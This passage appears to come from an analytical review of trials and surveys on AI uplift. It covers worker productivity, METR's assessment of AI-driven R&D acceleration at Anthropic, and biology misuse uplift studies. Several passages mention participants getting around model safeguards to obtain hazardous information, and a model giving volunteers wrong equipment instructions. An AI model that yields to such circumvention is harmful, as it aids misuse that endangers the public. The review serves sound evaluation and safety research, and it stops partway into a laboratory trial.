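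Other results are also mixed. Fan cites a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which people who had used AI later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it, mainly because of those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found a small gain in a study of more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. The students practised mathematics on the same software, with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Among those who also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, students with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it a week later on material from the first exercise.

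That gain was only marginally significant, and it was the most favourable of several comparisons. But the test also included a question on a topic the students had not practised, and the tutor made essentially no difference to their scores on it. This question works as a placebo test, because if the tutor had just happened to go to better students, they should have scored higher on both topics.

In Argentina, the less-educated participants also kept a little of their gain, scoring 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar controls once the assistant was gone. This is weak evidence of learning. The questions came straight afterwards and concerned the same business problem, so people may just have remembered what the AI told them. The better-educated AI users again outscored the less-educated ones, by 0.20 standard deviations.

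Two trials with lawyers and law students bear on who keeps the gains from using AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that law students who used AI early in a piece of legal analysis did better later, when they no longer had it. Midwest Frontier AI, a blog, points out that the other group could use AI for final editing, so the trial had no group that worked entirely without it.

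Contractor and Reyes also describe a trial of a drafting assistant for patent lawyers, run by David Autor and others, in which senior lawyers later improved at working without AI but junior lawyers did not. An assistant could therefore narrow the gap between what junior and senior staff produce with it while widening the gap between what they can do alone. The trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes training in how to use the assistant as well as access to it, so the senior lawyers' lasting gain may be partly due to the training.

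## Claims that rest on self-reports or on one company's record

Most of the trials described so far included comparable work done without AI. Many of the largest reported gains have no such comparison. People who report their own speed-up compare the work they did with how they imagine doing it unaided. A company that compares this year with last year uses last year as a substitute for this year without AI, although much else will have changed.

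### Asking people to imagine working without AI

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value, because people can save a lot of time on work of little value. For value, it asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

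The median reported gains were 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the question, and 3 times in speed. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR expected people to report larger gains in speed than in value, but the difference was smaller than it expected. Perhaps few respondents spend much time on tasks that would not be worth doing without AI, or many were still thinking about speed when they answered the questions about value.

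The wording also affected the answers. METR designed two questions whose answers should agree. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value without it. But people's answers to the two questions differed noticeably.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work METR could examine, and it was confident that both were overstating the gain. Two others gave descriptions that did not fit METR's sense of what AI agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the agents had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The other two had given too little information to judge.

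### Why the answers are probably too high

People may misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI, as the developers in METR's first trial did. They may also count the full time saved on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Even if everyone answers correctly, the people who respond may not be typical. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Suppose a researcher emails 1,000 people, of whom 100 are three times as productive with AI and 900 are 1.2 times as productive. The average across all 1,000 is 1.38 times. If eight people from the first group and 12 from the second reply, the response rate is 2% and the average among respondents is 1.92 times. METR also recruited through its staff's professional networks and on X, and paid about 70% of participants.

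METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking this is because the employees knew about its earlier trial and corrected for the bias, which would suggest that everyone else's answers are too high. But the employees may have corrected too much, or may do work that AI helps with less.

METR removed ten of the original 359 respondents because their answers had too many contradictions or other signs of poor quality. This catches careless answers, but someone who mistakenly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work can still answer every question consistently.

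### What surveys can still contribute

Surveys are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies, where a trial that takes AI away from researchers would be expensive. Careful wording can also keep respondents from confusing speed with value, a known source of error. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of a team's work better than its members do.

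Surveys could also show a trend even if the answers are too high. If people always overstate their gain by the same factor, the rise from 1.3 to 2 is still a real increase of about 54%. METR's first trial offers a rough estimate of that factor. It found a 19% slowdown around March 2025, which means that developers worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey's 1.3 for that month is about 1.55 times as high. Dividing the 2 for March 2026 by 1.55 gives a gain of about 1.3 times. This is only an illustration, because the trial involved 16 developers doing a particular kind of work, and respondents were recalling March 2025 a year later. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would avoid relying on their memories.

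METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep it for a month, and some offered more than their entire estimated pay. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the value of the work.

### Anthropic's figures about its own staff

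Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported being 50% more productive with AI. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the engineers used Claude in 60% of their daily work, and 27% of the work they did with it would not otherwise have been done. If these shares apply to output, an engineer whose output rose from 100 units to 150 produced 90 units with Claude, including about 24 that would not otherwise have been produced. The gain is 50% if this extra work is as valuable as the rest, but 26% if it is worthless.

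Anthropic also reported that each engineer was submitting 67% more pull requests a day. That figure compares the company with its past, when it had fewer engineers and different projects, so it doesn't confirm the survey result. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the later eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Some of Anthropic's other staff surveys have been much smaller. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

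It isn't always clear what a reported gain means. Anthropic estimated a roughly fourfold gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one interpretation, which is that the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. The post calls a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. A fourfold gain in coding alone would be much easier to believe.

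### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a much more thorough investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

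METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
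| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Different assumptions produce results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement also drew on other internal evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

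METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's own index may understate how fast the company progressed before October 2025, which would make the later change look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing them with those developers' models understates Anthropic's recent progress. The other developers are not a control group, because their researchers use AI too.

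Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the newer, unreleased internal models makes a lasting change more likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. Changes in how developers build models can also speed up progress without AI assistants helping researchers. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of progress, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Around the same time, developers began using more reinforcement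 learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power to run their models. Reasoning models arrived partway through METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, so the baseline may average an older, slower trend with a newer one.

Even a well-measured acceleration on benchmarks may not extend to other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks with easily checked results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes later METR tests in which models did worse at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs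 useful.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's assessment is a before-and-after comparison. Its result combines the effect of AI with everything else that changed:

pace now − earlier pace = (pace now − pace now without AI) + (pace now without AI − earlier pace)

METR could estimate the left-hand side from benchmark scores, but nobody observed Anthropic's pace in 2026 without AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 20 afterwards, AI would account for about eight of the extra ten points. Anthropic would then have gained about 12 points a year without AI, only a little more than before.

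METR considered several other causes and was confident that one of them, faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models), did not explain the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up.

Hiring was harder to rule out. METR had data on staff numbers, but one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried many more ideas with AI. Both could be right about their own teams. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and that METR had no decisive evidence.

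METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, not the output of a statistical model. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so most of its effect presumably came from helping people.

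### Computing power for experiments

Training compute is not the only kind that matters. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to give them more of it. He estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. His calculation uses a model in which

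software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. As an illustration, suppose that AI doubles the amount of labour and that the company also doubles its R&D compute, both relative to their earlier trends. Progress then doubles. Extra labour alone would have made it 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, so AI seems to account for 46% of the extra pace. But extra compute alone would have made it only 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast, which leaves 63% for AI. The two inputs multiply each other's effect, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

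AI's share also depends on why the company bought the compute. If it bought the compute because revenue had grown, the compute is a rival explanation, and an estimate of AI's effect should leave out what the compute contributed. If it bought the compute because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, the extra compute is partly a result of AI. Its contribution should then count as AI's if the question is how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI assistance, but not if the question is what AI would do with a fixed amount of compute. Tadepalli's objection is therefore strongest against claims about AI assistance alone.

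The growth of R&D compute also affects how much faster individual researchers must have become. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute had also doubled relative to its trend, the range of four to nine times would fall to 2 to 4.5 times.

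Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that her figure of ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The staff gave that figure in informal Slack polls in October 2026, answering with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match adds little support for AI's role, because Cotra's calculation already assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration.

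### A threshold of two

As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's warning threshold is a pace double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators.

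Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that it is plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The benchmark data cannot settle the question, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Whether AI caused enough of the acceleration is even more uncertain.

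### What readers cannot check

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) says the missing material includes detailed estimates of AI's contribution, data on improvements in algorithms, intermediate measures from training, and forecasts for future models. Cotra adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can therefore examine the argument for faster benchmark progress in some detail, but they must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

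METR also reached no conclusion about how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and capabilities work, because the company dropped that planned check midway. Some of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, so outside researchers might have read it differently. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient.

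Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He may well be right, but the estimate is still hard to verify. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see the full assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

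### Comparisons a company could make

Anthropic already records the date when each internal model becomes available to most of its staff. It could give a new model to some randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Differences between the two groups during those weeks would then come from the model or from chance, because hiring, new methods and company-wide growth in compute would affect both groups equally on average.

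This design has its own difficulties. Later teams would still have the previous model, so the comparison would measure the new model's advantage over the old one, as in METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Early teams might also share improved code with the others, which would shrink the measured difference, or use up computing time that the others needed, which would exaggerate it. Because all the teams contribute to the same final model, researchers would have to measure something smaller, such as how many useful experiments each team completes. With only a few dozen teams, the trial might be able to detect only a large effect.

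Comparing stages of model training would be less disruptive. If AI caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up most in the stages where researchers rely on it most. The comparison could still mislead if the company also hired most heavily in those stages, so it would need records of staff and compute for each stage. The published assessment gives no figures for individual stages.

METR's survey team suggests checking self-reports by asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. People would have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access would provide the missing evidence of how they work without AI. But as in METR's second trial, the people who benefit most from AI might refuse to take part.

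## Trials of hazardous biology done on screen or on paper

AI companies and governments also study whether AI could help someone with little training misuse biology. Most of these trials involve no laboratory work. Volunteers answer questions or write plans, and researchers score the results. The volunteers seldom rely on AI for this kind of work, so they have less reason than METR's developers to refuse to work without it.

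The usual comparison group is an internet-only control, which may use ordinary online resources but no AI models. The trials therefore estimate what AI adds for a volunteer who already has the internet:

uplift = average score with AI and the internet − average score with the internet alone

An alarming answer from a chatbot adds nothing to this difference if people without AI can find the same information with a search engine.

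### RAND and OpenAI in 2024

Two early trials came out about a week apart. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial at RAND in which 12 teams of three played attackers. Three teams were assigned to each of four scenarios. One team in each scenario had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per person. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

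Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time. But there were only 12 teams, and the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8, so the trial can't rule out that AI improved the plans by more than a fifth. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were at least about 1.4 points.

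With so few teams, one unusual plan can change the result. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario, and it scored lowest of the four. Without that scenario, the difference grows from −0.2 to about −0.6. Scores varied even more among three extra teams, all with AI. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 1.25 and 2.12, while a team of AI specialists got the highest score of any team, 5.24, mainly by reading published research carefully. However, fewer graders scored the specialists' plan, and they skipped the group discussion, after which other teams' scores fell by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI.

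OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, then randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

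These figures don't show that experts benefit more from AI than students, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of people with and without AI within each group, but not a fair comparison between experts and students.

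The lack of significance also depended on how many comparisons OpenAI made. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three would look significant by luck. To prevent this, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it here to 0.001. They acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested nothing else. The marking scheme may also have hidden some of the gain, because people who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in the same category.

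Neither trial showed that LLMs have no effect, although two forum posts were titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. Showing no effect requires a narrow confidence interval around zero, and RAND's was two points wide. OpenAI's best estimates for accuracy and completeness were all positive, and it concluded that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

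RAND's trial contains separate evidence that the plans were poor. Every plan had flaws that needed correcting, whether or not it was made with AI. But the plans may have been flawed partly because the task was so hard, or because the volunteers were unlike real attackers, and either could hide a benefit of using AI.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Two years later, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found much larger gains with newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming. Novices working with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the scores the researchers discuss, in percent.

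| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | AI alone | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | – | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | 10.7 (best model 21.1) | – |
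| ABC-Bench, task with the largest gain | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

Overall, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or by a factor of about three and a half. The abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (odds are right answers divided by wrong ones). Its 95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is far from 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

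The way the researchers recruited and assigned people leaves more room for doubt. Ten people did the written tasks over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, and most were on-site staff. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues classified everyone as a biology novice based on self-reported backgrounds, but some had tested language models or written prompts before. Those participants may have been better at using AI than most people who know no biology.

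The ten participants alternated between working with and without AI on a fixed rota. Comparing each person with themselves controls for lasting differences in skill, but the tasks were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. Participants picked tasks from a shared spreadsheet, giving priority to whichever test had the fewest answers so far. Anyone who knew that their next turn was without AI could have chosen an easier-looking question, though nothing suggests that anyone did. The written results also come from only ten people, however many questions they answered.

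The 47 programmers received their task and condition at random, and most did one task. About 15 people attempted each programming task, so the largest gain in the table comes from a very small comparison.

Attrition is hard to judge because the description of the methods does not include the number of people who started and left. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early, after a few participants found its questions posted online. A few LAB-Bench questions were online too, but they continued with that test and asked participants not to look at the answers. The leak weakens one of the study's more interesting results, that novices with AI beat the best model working alone on Humanity's Last Exam.

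The comparison with experts favors the novices. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but they had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and worked without AI. The result is evidence that AI can make up for a lack of training on such questions, but it doesn't show that novices would match experts who had the same tools and time.

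Only one task allowed the full 13 hours mentioned in the abstract, and on that task AI made no detectable difference. All participants received the key scientific paper at the start, which Zhang and colleagues suggest changed the task from finding information to reading it. If so, much of AI's advantage on other tasks may come from helping people find the right source, and giving the internet-only group a good reading list would narrow the gap. But this is one task with about 15 people, and its instructions accidentally left out a required part of the answer.

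### Company trials

Companies have also run trials of their own models, often with few people. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. Even a trial with ten people in each group has 80% power only for detecting effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Even so, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which found a notable gain on a planning task, contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model.

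Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger trial, with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored significantly higher, averaging 0.64 out of 1 compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Graders did not consider any plan fully workable. The trial is better evidence than one with eight people, but its participants were experts, so it can't confirm the results for novices.

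Outsiders often can't judge these trials because the reports leave out too much. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that model reports may not reveal whether participants had a day or a week. Meta's 2025 report on its Llama 4 model mentions a trial with novices but gives no results.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would fill some of these gaps. Companies would name the exact model version, list the active safeguards, describe any human comparison group and state in advance which results would rule a danger in or out. If a detail were too dangerous to publish, the company would show it to an independent body, which would vouch for it in the report. The main standard covers tests of models rather than people, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

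### Which threats are new with AI

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people, listed nine threats to uplift studies, and used their own judgement to rate how specific each threat is to AI. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although companies run many of the least documented trials. The table shows the five threats they rated most specific to AI.

| Threat | How new it is | Remedies suggested |
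|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | New with AI | Developers guarantee a fixed version |
| It is unclear what the control group should be allowed to use | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Shared conventions for control groups |
| Participants differ in skill with AI | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Measure it, give training, balance the groups |
| Controls use AI or pick up ideas from those who do | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Monitoring, restricted laptops, separate schedules |
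| Participants know which group they are in | Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Graders or analysts who don't know the groups |

The other four were rated as familiar problems that AI makes more common or more severe: narrow tasks, recruitment, poor documentation, and the difficulty of applying results to later models.

### Volunteers who stand in for attackers

Safety rules make volunteers even less like the attackers they represent. OpenAI accepted only people who passed a criminal background check. Its students, whose median age was 25, were also older and more experienced than it had expected.

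Average scores are a poor guide if the danger comes from a few unusual people. Suppose AI would turn 2% of novices from failures into successes and do nothing for the rest. A trial with 25 people in its AI group would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and the average would barely move. OpenAI tried to allow for this by also counting the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more answers reached that level with GPT-4, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

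Volunteers also have different reasons to persist than attackers do. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 an hour for written work and $50 for programming, with no bonus for correct answers on the written tasks. Participants could stop if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly report. A determined attacker without AI might keep searching for weeks, so some of the measured uplift may reflect people in the control group getting bored and giving up.

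### Keeping AI out of the control group

Control groups could easily follow an "internet only" rule a few years ago, but search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues told controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out, and OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone in the control group who used an AI search tool. These rules keep AI out of the control group, but hardly anyone outside a trial still searches this way.

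The right control group depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Suppose novices score 5 with no AI, 15 with models that anyone can already use, and 18 with a new model. AI as a whole adds 13 points, but releasing the new model adds only 3. A company that compares each model only with existing ones could report a small gain every time while the total keeps growing, which one of the practitioners called the "boiling frog" problem.

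Contamination by chatbots is harder to prevent. OpenAI took away the experts' phones and had someone watch their screens. Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the models on their own platform, but they could not see whether anyone used a chatbot elsewhere. They argue that people paid by the hour had little reason to. Any cheating would have shrunk the measured gain, so it can't explain the large gains they found.

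Practitioners also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit without penalty that they had used AI, so that researchers could estimate how much contamination there was. Excluding those who admit it could bring back selection bias, because they may be the participants who found the tasks hardest.

### Models that change and participants who know their group

One practitioner was planning a cyber-security trial when the model began refusing requests it had previously answered. The model's name had not changed, but the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a model adds 20 points in the first month of a trial and, after such a change, nothing in the second, the average gain of 10 describes neither version. The comparison with the control group is also biased if more of that group worked in one month than in the other and the tasks or participants changed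 between months.

Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study gained access to a new model, Claude Opus 4, halfway through. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. A more widely used update could have affected the results much more.

Safeguards are one of the things that change between model versions, and their effect is hard to measure. The study's abstract reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting hazardous information from the models. That figure comes from an automated search of participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, so people who didn't mention the subject were counted as having little difficulty. It also equals 69 out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so it probably counts some people more than once.

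Participants' expectations may also have affected this study. The ten people on the rota had worked with AI and then had to work without it. After each task without AI, the suggested topics for their comments included obstacles that AI might have helped them overcome. This reminder could easily discourage someone before the next task, which would exaggerate the uplift.

Even when graders aren't told who used AI, they may be able to tell from the writing. Participants with AI in this study wrote more than twice as much per response and used more step-by-step lists. Multiple-choice answers avoid this problem. OpenAI's graders had to judge written answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that its completeness scores might partly reflect how much detail people wrote down rather than how much they had found.

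### When the AI answers the question

AI can raise a person's score without making the person more capable. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 80% of participants with AI asked it for direct answers to key questions. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored nearly twice as high as novices who used it, so those novices would have scored higher by copying its answers.

The higher scores still count as uplift, because access to AI caused them. Whether they matter for safety depends on what the person has to do next. An attacker can use a copied answer as well as one they worked out themselves, provided they can tell it is correct. The novices often couldn't. When those with AI reported complete confidence, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for controls. Practical work also requires skills that a chatbot can't supply by answering a question, which is why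 *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory.

Researchers can at least report the score of AI working alone, as this study did. If people with AI only match that score, the trial has mostly measured the model, and a cheaper test without volunteers would have given a similar answer. If they fall short, as they did on several of these tests, the result depends on how well people currently use AI, and it could rise with practice even if the model never improves.

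### Whether small trials should test or describe

Researchers disagree about how strict these trials should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines, which include planning for enough statistical power, publishing the analysis plan beforehand and reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals. The guidelines require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the impact of AI. They also recommend labels such as "suggestive" or "strong" for results, instead of "significant" or "not significant".

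The threshold is stricter because the field is young and false alarms could set bad precedents. Suppose researchers run 100 trials and AI has a real effect in ten of them. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, they can expect to detect eight of the real effects and raise four or five false alarms, so more than a third of their positive findings will be wrong. At 0.005, they can expect only about one false alarm in 200 such trials.

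At the stricter threshold of 0.005, trials of the same size miss more real effects. To have 80% power for an effect of half a standard deviation, a trial needs about 63 people per group at a threshold of 0.05 and 107 at 0.005. With only 63 per group at 0.005, power falls to 50%, and the trials miss five of the ten real effects instead of two. OpenAI argued that in tests for dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. On that view, a threshold of 0.005 makes the more serious error more likely in order to reduce the less serious one.

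Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject hypothesis testing for these studies altogether. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. They randomly gave five employees ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the others. The table of results and the text both give totals of four and three after a second attempt, but the text mentions only one extra success in the internet-only group, which would bring that group's total to two.

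With five people per group, no result could have met the 0.005 threshold. If everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone else had failed, the p-value from the standard exact test would still have been 0.008. The outcomes were also hard to interpret because experts helped participants who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no test is not useful because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record where people go wrong and how they use AI at each stage. In early versions of the exercise, for example, ChatGPT told volunteers to press red buttons that did not exist on the equipment. A p-value would not have revealed this error, and knowing about it can help people design safeguards, such as having models refuse to give instructions for certain machines.

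They still want large samples. Their rule of thumb is that the size of the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so a trial needs around 100 people in the AI group to have a reasonable chance of seeing a success that happens once in 100 tries. Most of the trials described here had smaller AI groups. Crediting a success to AI also requires knowing how often people succeed without it.

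Their case is strongest for pilots, where researchers are still finding out what can go wrong. It is weaker for trials that inform a release, because companies do make yes-or-no decisions about safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Detailed notes on how people used a model can't establish that it made them more successful.

A company that wants to call a model safe needs to show that any gain is smaller than some dangerous amount, so the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than whether the gain is statistically significant. RAND's trial could rule out gains of more than about 0.8 points on its nine-point scale. Whether that is reassuring depends on how large a gain would be dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that this was not yet clear.

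## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested beginners on laboratory work instead of written plans. The trial was about 15 times the size of the Los Alamos pilot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the results.

Most of the participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with this kind of laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, four hours a day on weekdays. The researchers gave them goals, harmless materials and safety training, but no instructions. Three of the five tasks formed a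 "core sequence" that stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic code.

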